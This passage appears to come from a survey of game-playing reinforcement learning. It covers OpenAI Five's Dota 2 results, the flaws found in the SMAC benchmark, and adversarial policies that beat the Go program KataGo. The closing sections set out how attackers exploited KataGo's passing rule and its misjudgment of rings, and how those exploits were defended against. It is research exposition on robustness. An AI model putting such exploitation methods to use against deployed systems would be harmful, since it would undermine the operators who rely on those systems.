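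OpenAI attributed the later improvement to eight times more training. From October 2018 on, OpenAI Five won all twelve of the professional games that Berner and colleagues list, against Team Lithium, SG Esports, Alliance and finally OG, the reigning champions. It beat OG in San Francisco on April 13, 2019, winning both games, in 38 and 21 minutes. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG opened with an unorthodox line-up designed to exploit OpenAI Five's supposed weakness against early ambushes and unpredictable play.

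Two games are weak evidence on their own, since a team would win both against an equal opponent a quarter of the time. The run of twelve is much stronger evidence, although the network changed between matches. OG were also no longer clearly the best team. Irpan (2019) noted that one rating list ranked them eleventh, but he did not think this mattered much, given the other victories.

Irpan also picked out a comment by OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein. N0tail thought his team would win at least one of five further games, and that after 50 games they would "start winning very very reliably." He believed the bots had exploitable flaws in how they dealt with vision, meaning what each team can see. The exhibition match ended after two games, so it couldn't test this.

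### Arena

To find out whether people could reliably beat the agent, OpenAI next let anyone play against it from April 18 to 21, 2019, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. In competitive mode, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them (99.4%) and lost 42. Some accounts apply the 99.4% win rate to 42,729 games, but that total includes cooperative games, in which people played alongside the bots.

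Berner and colleagues counted abandoned games as wins for OpenAI Five when they calculated its 99.4% win rate. People abandoned 3,140 games, some straight after choosing heroes. Without the abandoned games, it lost 42 of 4,117, or 1.0% instead of 0.6%. People often quit because they were losing, so leaving out every abandoned game understates OpenAI Five's win rate, and a fair loss rate is between the two.

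The losses were also unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that 29 teams won at least once and that one of them won ten times. The other 28 teams therefore shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Engadget also reports that three other teams each won three games in a row, which can't be right if these totals are correct.

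OpenAI had switched learning off, so every team faced the same fixed policy. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that teams responded by repeating whatever had worked, though it doesn't describe their tactics. One hint comes from a Reddit question-and-answer session that nadipity, a member of OpenAI's team, ran during the event. A player who had watched the human victories thought the bots reacted to what they could see but failed to anticipate ambushes by hidden enemies, which fits N0tail's comment about vision. OpenAI's Susan Zhang replied that it was hard to explain the network's play in terms of human reasoning, and nobody in the discussion tested either explanation.

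The team with ten wins matters more for reliability than the other winners. The average failure rate of about 1% describes games against typical Arena visitors and is the wrong figure for a team that has found a working strategy, because a fixed policy can repeat the same mistake every time an opponent recreates the situation that causes it.

An open test brings in opponents who play differently from professionals and have no reputation to protect. In 2017, such opponents had already exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's one-against-one bot, which the professional player Sumail called unbeatable. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes how visitors to The International played more than 1,000 games against the bot, trying to win by any means, and found three types of exploit. In one, a player repeatedly lured newly arrived creeps into a chase until dozens were following, a situation very different from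 anything in the bot's training.

OpenAI Five held up much better than that. It won its first 458 Arena games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had cataloged its weaknesses without finding the easy exploits that work on scripted bots, and that this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust in the wild. His account of the players' results fits the record, but his conclusion about future systems goes too far. Arena lasted four days, and the average team played just over two games, so few people had the 50 attempts that N0tail wanted. More importantly, the players were attacking one policy in one game, and their failure to find easy exploits is little evidence that a different system would be robust.

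### A smaller version of Dota

All these results come from a reduced version of Dota 2. The full game had 117 heroes at the time, but both sides had to choose from the 17 that OpenAI Five could play. The engineers removed items that let a player control several units at once. They also wrote fixed rules for how OpenAI Five bought items, upgraded abilities, ran the courier that delivers items, and decided which items to keep ready for use.

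OpenAI Five trained with 17 heroes, which can form 6,188 different teams of five, or 0.004% of the roughly 168 million teams possible with 117 heroes. The small pool also made choosing heroes much easier. A separate program looked up the network's predicted chance of winning for all 4.9 million pairings of two teams and picked the hero whose worst-case chance was highest. With all 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairings, far too many to check.

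The restrictions removed strategies as well as heroes. In a Reddit discussion that the pseudonymous writer gwern started about the OG match, one participant pointed out that the pool lacked the fast-moving heroes people use for split pushing, which means avoiding big fights and attacking undefended buildings elsewhere. Split pushing is the usual counter to the massed attacks that OpenAI Five favored. OpenAI Five had also trained for the 17-hero game, which was unfamiliar to OG. Another participant noted that professionals had little reason to practice it because no tournament used it.

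It is unclear whether more training would have closed the gap. In small tests, expanding the pool from 17 heroes to 80 slowed early learning by only about 20%, and Berner and colleagues suggest that a full-strength agent might need about 20% more training. But OpenAI had already spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. Play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players, well below professional level, and OpenAI did not know why it was improving so slowly. The early-training tests may have missed a problem that appears only at high skill.

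Reaction speed is a weaker objection, because OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a person in a simple laboratory test. But it read the game's data directly and received everything visible at once, while a human has to move the camera and open menus. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI Five was better than the world champions at 17-hero Dota 2, but doesn't show that it could have beaten them at the full game.

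### Does the game resemble the real world?

According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI chose Dota 2 because elaborate video games share some of the real world's complexity and, unlike chess or Go, unfold continuously. They pointed to long time horizons, hidden information, and many possible observations and actions.

OpenAI has good evidence that longer time horizons improved play. It took a trained network and continued training it with discount factors closer to 1, which give distant rewards more weight. The network's win rate kept rising up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes. A reward that far away still counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and the algorithm could evidently connect it with actions taken thousands of steps earlier.

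However, the game lacks several features that make the real world hard. OpenAI could run it on thousands of machines at once, and a fatal mistake lost the bots one point. Valve could also supply frozen versions of the game, whereas engineers can't freeze a road network until a driving policy has caught up. The bots needed these versions because each update meant more training. David Farhi of OpenAI said in the Reddit session that the main difficulty with keeping the bots online was that they would fall further behind with every update.

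Berner and colleagues expect their methods to solve any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams that engineers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. This prediction is narrower than the comparison with the real world because it leaves out traffic, which isn't zero-sum, and any task without a fast and accurate simulator. OpenAI also acknowledged that its algorithms might need too much experience to be practical outside games and simulators.

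### The robotic hand

OpenAI's best response to that problem was its work on a robotic hand. It trained the hand's controller entirely in simulation, using Rapid, the system it had built to run PPO on thousands of machines for Dota 2. The physical hand could then turn a block around in its fingers.

In this case OpenAI reused the training method from Dota 2 for a robot hand, but it had to train a new network. The Dota 2 policy took inputs such as heroes' health and the time until a spell was ready, and its outputs were orders to move, attack or cast, so it could not have controlled the hand's joints. OpenAI Five's record in Arena also can't be used to estimate how often the hand will drop the block.

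The game policy did transfer to one new situation within Dota 2. OpenAI trained it only with copies of itself as teammates, but it could also play alongside people controlling some of its team's heroes. OpenAI was surprised at how well this worked, though its evidence was mostly testers' impressions, and it did not report how much unfamiliar teammates weakened the bots' play.

### General-purpose models in the same genre

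OpenAI Five could only play Dota 2. In 2026, general-purpose models with no special training for the game still did badly at this type of game in real time. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three such models on League of Legends, Dota 2's main rival. The models received screenshots and controlled the mouse and keyboard, and the game did not pause while they decided what to do.

The 36 tasks were much easier than winning a match. In one, the model had to reach level 4 within eight minutes, and in another it had to kill a computer opponent set to beginner difficulty. Two experienced human players showed that all 36 were possible. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed nine, or 25%. Across all 324 runs, the models passed none of the 45 checks for killing an enemy hero or the 27 for helping a teammate do so.

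Delay was part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 7.5 seconds to respond at its lowest reasoning setting and 16.7 at its highest. It completed only six tasks at the highest setting, but with one run per task, the drop from nine could be chance. The harm from delay was clearer in one case where a model took 145 seconds to respond to a screenshot of a fight. By the time it clicked, its hero had died and returned to base, and an inactivity warning covered the spot it had chosen on the battlefield.

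Yu points out that these scores don't show how the models would compare with a trained game agent. OpenAI Five received exact game data every 0.13 seconds and had 45,000 years of practice. Faster responses alone wouldn't be enough, since DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash took only about three seconds to respond at its lowest setting but completed just two tasks. In one recorded game, it spent many of its turns clicking on the wrong parts of the shop menu.

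## StarCraft unit battles as a research benchmark

Few laboratories could afford to repeat AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. Much of the academic research on cooperating agents has instead used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of short battles between small armies in StarCraft II. One training run takes 8 to 16 hours on a gaming graphics card. SMAC was perhaps the field's most popular benchmark until researchers found that agents could win many of its battles with almost no information about what was happening.

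### One agent per unit

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC because most papers on cooperative agents used one-off toy problems, sometimes tuned to the paper's own method. This made it hard to tell whether the field was making progress.

In SMAC each unit has its own agent, whereas AlphaStar controlled its whole army with one network. A SMAC agent sees units only within a radius of nine and can shoot only within a radius of six. It can't tell whether a teammate outside its view is far away or dead, and it can't send messages. At each step it can stop, move in one of four directions or attack a particular enemy in range. The game's scripted AI controls the enemy army.

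Each of the 14 maps fixes the units on both sides. On one of the easiest, each army has two Stalkers, which shoot, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. On the map called corridor, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings and have to block a narrow passage so that the enemy can't surround them. The team shares a reward for damaging and killing enemies, with a large bonus for winning.

The score is the win rate over 32 test battles, which the agents play every 10,000 steps while training pauses. A battle that runs out of time counts as a loss. Samvelyan and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the median result. Thirty-two battles are enough to compare weak methods but too few to measure rare failures. A team that loses one battle in twenty has about a 19% chance of winning all 32.

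### QMIX and the value of a joint action

Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each action, the return it should lead to, and pick the action with the highest value. This is difficult for a team because five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and each agent has to choose its own action without seeing what the others see.

Value decomposition gives each agent *a* its own value function, Qₐ, which depends only on what that agent has observed and done. During training, the algorithm combines these into a value for the whole team, Q_tot. The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds them up, so the sum is highest when every agent picks its own highest-valued action.

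Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, showed that the combination doesn't have to be a sum. It only has to be monotonic:

∂Q_tot/∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent *a*.

QMIX combines the agents' values into a team value using a mixing network whose weights are never negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can therefore choose its action alone, and five agents with ten actions each compare 50 values instead of 100,000. Other networks set the mixing weights from the full state of the game, which is available during training. The agents don't need the mixing network when they act.

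Rashid and colleagues used a small game for two agents to show the difference. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe game, which pays the team 7 whatever they do next, and a risky game with these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to choose the risky game and have both agents play B, for a payoff of 8. VDN can't represent this table because it sums the agents' values, so agent 2's switch from A to B must add the same amount whatever agent 1 does. Here the switch adds 1 if agent 1 plays A and 7 if agent 1 plays B. The best fit by squared error gives a value of 6.5 for both playing B, which is less than the safe game's 7, so VDN chooses the safe game. In the experiment, VDN learned a value of 6.51 for both playing B and collected 7, while QMIX learned 8.00 and collected 8.

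QMIX can't exactly represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, as when the two robots meet in a corridor.

QMIX had the best overall results of the methods that Samvelyan and colleagues tested on SMAC. It won at least 97% of battles on the five easiest maps but almost none on several of the hardest.

### How tuning changed the ranking

MAPPO, which later trained the agents that set speed limits on Interstate 24, seemed an unlikely rival to QMIX. Researchers generally believed that PPO needed more experience than methods like QMIX, which store old games and learn from them repeatedly. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested this belief in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, using 23 SMAC maps, including some that Samvelyan and colleagues had dropped from their main list. They trained each method six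 times and searched equally widely for good settings for MAPPO and QMIX. The better of two MAPPO versions had a median win rate at least as high as QMIX's on every map, though the lead was often small.

| Map | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 49% | 39% | 94% |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 3% | 9% | 88% |
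| Corridor | 1% | 84% | 100% |

QMIX's win rate on the corridor map rose from 1% in the 2019 paper to 84% in the 2021 paper, with different settings and up to 10 million training steps instead of the usual 2 million. A new method that won half its battles on this map would have looked much better than QMIX by the 2019 figure but much worse by the 2021 one.

MAPPO was just as sensitive to its settings. PPO can learn from a whole batch of games at once or split the batch into smaller parts. Yu and colleagues found that using the whole batch gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps, while splitting it into four made MAPPO fail on every map they selected for that comparison. Splitting batches is common in single-agent work, so a researcher who copied the usual settings could easily have concluded that PPO doesn't work well for teams of agents.

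When each agent's critic received only that agent's observations, performance was about the same as MAPPO's on most maps. This suggested that hidden information wasn't much of an obstacle in SMAC.

### Winning with little more than a clock

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested this suspicion by using MAPPO and QMIX to train policies that received the time step and the agent's identity number, but nothing about the position or health of any unit. MAPPO's critic and QMIX's mixing network still had the full state during training, as usual. For comparison, they trained policies that received all the usual observations as well as the time step.

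The restricted agents' one other source of information was the list SMAC gives every agent of the actions it can currently take. Attacking an enemy is on the list only if that enemy is in range, so the agents could tell which enemies were close, but not where they were or how badly they were hurt.

The restricted MAPPO policies won as often as the normal ones on at least four maps, including the one with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side. In Yu and colleagues' tests, normal MAPPO agents won 97% to 100% of battles on those four maps. With 27 Marines against 30, the restricted policies did much worse than the normal ones but still had a high win rate. There were only four maps where neither algorithm could train a good restricted policy, and the enemy had more units on all four.

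SMAC's battles hardly vary. The same units start in the same places against the same script, so a team can learn a fixed sequence of moves and repeat it. If nothing in a game is random, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the time step. A high win rate on such a map shows that training found a good sequence, which may be hard to do, but it doesn't show that the agents can react to an unexpected situation.

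A second experiment supported this explanation. Ellis and colleagues trained a network, with every observation blanked out, to predict the Q_tot values of trained QMIX teams. On all but one of the maps tested, the typical error was less than 12% of the average value, so the time step alone was enough to predict roughly how well a battle would go.

### What SMACv2 changed

SMACv2 randomizes each battle's units, drawn from three types, and their starting positions, which either face the enemy or are surrounded by it. Units also have sight and attack ranges close to those in the real game, instead of one range for all. Policies given little more than the timestep failed on every SMACv2 map. Normal QMIX and MAPPO agents could still win many battles between equal armies, but they won very few with 20 units against 23.

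Ellis and colleagues removed the changes one at a time from the maps with five units a side to find out which mattered most. Without random starting positions, MAPPO's win rate rose to nearly 100%. Using a single unit type also made the battles much easier, while removing the new ranges had little effect.

A harder variant of the benchmark is designed to make hidden information matter. Only the first agent to spot an enemy is guaranteed to see it, and in the recommended setting its teammates can't see that enemy at all while the first agent is alive. The variant also removes the list of available actions. QMIX and MAPPO both did badly under these rules, although they came close to winning consistently on some maps when every agent could see every enemy in range.

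SMACv2 tests whether agents use their observations better than SMAC does, but it hardly tests distribution shift. Training and test battles come from the same random process, with the same unit-type probabilities, and the enemy follows the same script in both.

### Random seeds and selected maps

Two training runs of the same program can produce very different policies. Each run starts from a seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training. In an invented example, a laboratory trains two methods six times each and records the win rates.

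| | Win rates in six runs (%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90, 88, 86, 85, 20, 15 | 64 | 85.5 |
| Method B | 75, 74, 72, 70, 70, 68 | 71.5 | 71 |

A has the higher median, but B has the higher mean. If the laboratory could do only three runs of A, it might get the first three, which average 88%, or the last three, which average 40%. In 16 of the 20 possible sets of three A runs, the average is lower than that of any three runs of B, while in the other four A looks much better.

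In battles of three Stalkers and five Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots, Yu and colleagues found median win rates of 84% for MAPPO and 83% for QMIX. But the standard deviation between runs was 34 percentage points for MAPPO and only 5 for QMIX. Samvelyan and colleagues had recommended the median to limit the effect of outliers, but here the outliers are failed training runs. An engineer who can test a policy before using it can discard the failed runs, but then has to train again.

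In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Papers also reported very different win rates for QMIX on the same map. Differences in game version and training length explained some of the variation, but gaps remained even after the reviewers accounted for every detail the papers mentioned.

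The choice of maps can also change the ranking. Gorsane and colleagues went back to the original SMAC data, in which QMIX clearly beat VDN across all 14 maps. They then picked six maps, two each of easy, medium and hard, which was a typical selection for a paper at the time. QMIX's advantage disappeared, and VDN even seemed to learn faster. The final win rates that Samvelyan and colleagues published show the same effect:

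| Map | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers against 1 Spine Crawler | 100% | 100% |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 91% | 87% |
| 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings on each side | 94% | 85% |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 70% | 70% |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 0% | 3% |
| Corridor | 0% | 1% |
| **Average of these six** | **59%** | **58%** |
| **Average of all 14** | **53%** | **65%** |

A researcher who chose maps after seeing the results could therefore support either conclusion without reporting a single false number.

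Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard protocol to prevent this. Researchers would train each method ten times, give every method the same computing budget for tuning, and report 95% confidence intervals. To combine results across maps, they would average the middle half of the scores, which limits the effect of outliers without ignoring as much data as the median does. They would also publish their settings, code and raw results. Benchmark designers would specify a minimum set of maps that everyone must use.

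The protocol would make comparisons fairer, but it couldn't have revealed SMAC's main weakness, which is that agents could do well by learning a fixed sequence of moves. Ten runs with narrow confidence intervals would have measured the agents' performance precisely without showing how they achieved it.

### Learning opponents and tasks without enemies

SMACv2 kept the scripted enemy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a second team of learning agents in *StarCraft+*, but kept the units on each map fixed. They matched eight algorithms against each other in pairs, including QMIX and VDN but not MAPPO, on seven maps where both sides had the same units. Win rates fluctuated as each team adapted to the other, and no algorithm was best on every map. DOP, a method that trains policies using a critic, led on four maps for most of training, and QMIX led on two.

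A learning opponent makes it harder to win by exploiting one script, but the score then depends on how strong the opponent is. If all eight algorithms improved equally, their win rates against each other would stay the same. The results also don't show how MAPPO would have ranked.

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 algorithms on tasks with no enemy team, such as fetching shelves in a simulated warehouse or gathering food that several agents must pick up together. Some methods that had led on SMAC or in simulated football did worse than older, simpler ones. EMC, which rewards agents for curiosity and had done well on SMAC, took an average of 19 days to train on the three warehouse tasks. MAA2C, a standard method with a centralized critic, took nine hours and scored higher on all three.

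The ranking of the algorithms also changed from task to task. In a cooperative version of Pong, QMIX scored about 200 and MAPPO scored 13. When eight agents gathered food on a large grid, MAPPO scored 0.41 and QMIX scored 0.02. In one layout of the kitchen game Overcooked, where the agents played with their training partners, no algorithm learned a useful policy.

These results are good evidence that a high rank on SMAC doesn't carry over to other cooperative tasks, but weaker evidence about which algorithm is best. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used settings from the original papers or the software's defaults. Yu and colleagues had shown how much settings can matter, but Papadopoulos and colleagues report that their preliminary tests found no significant differences from tuning. They trained each method five times and gave 75% confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as the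 95% intervals that Gorsane and colleagues recommended.

### Scores or understanding

Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the field pays too much attention to scores. He points out that hardly anyone needs a superhuman player of old video games. Researchers hope their methods will work on other problems, so they need to know why a method succeeds and which conditions it depends on.

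The gap in his title is between the mathematical problem a paper describes and the one its software implements. His examples come from Atari games, a standard benchmark for single agents. Two popular software libraries end a training episode by default when the player loses a life, and two others continue until the game is over. This setting can change an agent's score considerably, although all four libraries appear to offer the same game. Castro also shows that the choice of Atari games can reverse the ranking of two well-known algorithms, much as QMIX's lead over VDN depended on the maps.

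SMAC is a clear example of such a gap, though Castro doesn't discuss it. Each battle is formally defined as a problem in which agents with partial information have to coordinate, but the battles in the software varied so little that on some maps the agents could ignore nearly all of that information.

The main argument for fixed benchmarks is that they made methods comparable. Before SMAC, a paper could report success on a problem that nobody else had tried. Gorsane and colleagues discovered that QMIX's results were inconsistent, which was possible only because dozens of groups had used the same maps. They could also redo the original comparison because Samvelyan and colleagues had published the data from every run. Gorsane and colleagues want more tests with unfamiliar tasks, but they note that randomly generated ones can make progress harder to measure, and they still recommend fixed sets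 for some research.

This defense is convincing as far as comparing methods goes, and it is compatible with Castro's argument that researchers should keep using old benchmarks, even ones where scores can hardly rise any further, to study how algorithms behave. Ellis and colleagues did this when they took away the agents' observations, using existing maps and algorithms. Their most useful result was that some win rates stayed the same.

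## Go and Stratego: beating champions and resisting exploitation

Researchers have tested KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, against an opponent trained only to beat it, a kind of test that DeepMind did not publish for AlphaStar. KataGo is far better than any human professional, yet it lost 97% of its games against this opponent, which amateurs can beat. Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. Work on Stratego, another board game, instead aims for policies that no opponent can exploit.

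### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A connected group of stones comes off the board when enemy stones fill the last empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. The network's main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position.

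The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At each step down the tree, programs of this type follow the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result in the search so far, P is the probability the network gives it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.6 and 60 tries, so it scores 0.65. Move B has an average of only 0.50 and a probability of 0.1, but with just three tries it scores 0.75, so the search looks at B next. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. Each pass is called a visit, and more visits per move generally mean stronger play.

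*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how KataGo learns by playing both sides of a game, using search to choose moves. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the outcome of the search and its win estimates match the actual result. The search usually picks slightly better moves than the network would alone, so learning to imitate it improves the network. Training the network to make other predictions, such as who will own each point at the end, speeds up learning.

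After the equivalent of 513 days of training on one V100 graphics chip, an early version of KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on the same chip.

### Adversarial policies began with simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the method of attack in *Adversarial Policies*. They tested it on simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while a blocker using the adversarial policy won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

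To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. The runner then beat the same adversary in 99% of games, although it did worse against a normal blocker. The adversary had been winning by producing observations that disrupted the runner's policy. It had trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the runner.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But the researchers then attacked the retrained runner with a new adversary, which won at least as often as the old one had before the retraining, this time by tripping the runner up. These robots were well below human ability, so a much stronger policy might not have such weaknesses.

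### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They assumed the attacker could run a copy of the program and see the network's output for any position, but could not read or change its weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access. KataGo's policy stayed fixed throughout.

The adversary began with a random network and used KataGo's own training system, with a few changes. It played against KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's would have produced an ordinary Go player. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers started it against an early version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold.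 They later let KataGo search more before each move.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after only 20 V100-days of training. It relied on a technicality in the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, under which a few hopeless enemy stones can stop a player from scoring the area around them. KataGo passed while it was behind under these rules, the adversary passed too, and the game ended.

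The researchers then added a safety guard, a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the guarded version. They repeated the attack on that version, using 2,223 V100-days, about 14% of KataGo's own training budget. This produced what they call the cyclic adversary, which also beats KataGo without the guard:

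| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defense. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

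The adversary is a terrible Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles should matter less in games like Go as players improve. Their argument may still hold among players who are trying to play well, but a rating based on those players would not have shown that KataGo could lose to this opponent.

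### Why KataGo loses the ring of stones

In a typical loss, KataGo builds a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring, but it plays elsewhere because it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. Often the estimate drops sharply just one move before the adversary captures the ring, when it is too late to recover.

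The search can't reliably correct this mistake because it uses the same network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search tends to spend few visits on defending it. With enough visits, it may still reach the capture, which fits the lower win rates in the table.

It is less clear why the network misjudges rings. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that it had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 it differed sharply in a few channels. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. These results show roughly where in the network the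 problem lies, but not which calculation goes wrong.

### Other programs and human attackers

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search modeled every opponent as KataGo, so it often mispredicted other programs' moves. It still won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player this weak should never beat a superhuman program.

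People were better at adapting the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players later used the method against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

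These results weaken the objection that the attack needs special access. Training the adversary took millions of queries to the network, but once the weakness was known, a person could exploit programs whose networks they had never queried.

### Three defenses

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games, and it lost all 50 against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100-days, and it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

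*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense after more training, as well as two other defenses. The researchers wanted a program that makes no losing blunders a human would avoid and that no attacker can beat with little computing power.

**Training on attack positions.** The team attacked KataGo versions from December 2023 and May 2024, the later of which had over twice as much training on attack positions. Both were still superhuman, the 2023 version with just 64 visits, but both were vulnerable to new versions of the cyclic attack. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, in what the researchers call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones expecting to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input marks such moves as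 illegal. Training the gift adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

**Repeated attack and defense.** Starting from a 2022 KataGo network, the team alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each defensive phase, 18% of games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play to preserve KataGo's general skill, though the team was willing to lose some ordinary strength. With at least 16 visits, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but it rarely won every game, even against the adversary it had just trained on. The ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, and an adversary trained separately from the nine rounds did well at low visit counts.

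Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighboring areas. If that design caused the weakness to cyclic attacks, a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, might avoid it. The team trained one from scratch by self-play, and it also lost to a cyclic attack. It was weaker than KataGo, but they estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

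| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
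| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separate adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits hardly ever won at 4,096, a level at which the original adversary had easily beaten the undefended KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. But each program learned to handle the rings it had seen and then misjudged slightly different ones, while a novice can deal with them all after a short explanation.

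The vision transformer result makes convolutional networks an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that trains only against opponents that play as it does may never reach the positions that would correct its mistake. They suggest training against many more kinds of attack, or using methods that aim for an equilibrium.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

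Go is a two-player zero-sum game, and in such games there is a clear definition of a policy that cannot be exploited. Let J(π₁, π₂) be player 1's expected reward when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Player 2's reward is the opposite, −J. The minimax theorem states that

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of J(π₁, π₂) = v.

The left side is the highest average reward player 1 can guarantee, even if player 2 knows the policy and chooses the best reply. The right side is the lowest limit player 2 can put on player 1's average reward. Both sides equal v, the value of the game. With an equilibrium policy, player 1 therefore gets at least v on average, and player 2 at least −v, whatever the opponent does. If the players swap sides equally often, no opponent can expect to do better than tie against a player who uses equilibrium policies.

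Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, measure the distance from this ideal as

exploitability = [max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2.

Exploitability is what a perfect attacker would win on average by playing each side half the time. The cyclic attack shows that KataGo's exploitability is high, so its self-play had not reached an equilibrium.

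The guarantee applies to average results, so in a game with hidden information or chance, even a perfect equilibrium player loses some games to a lucky opponent.

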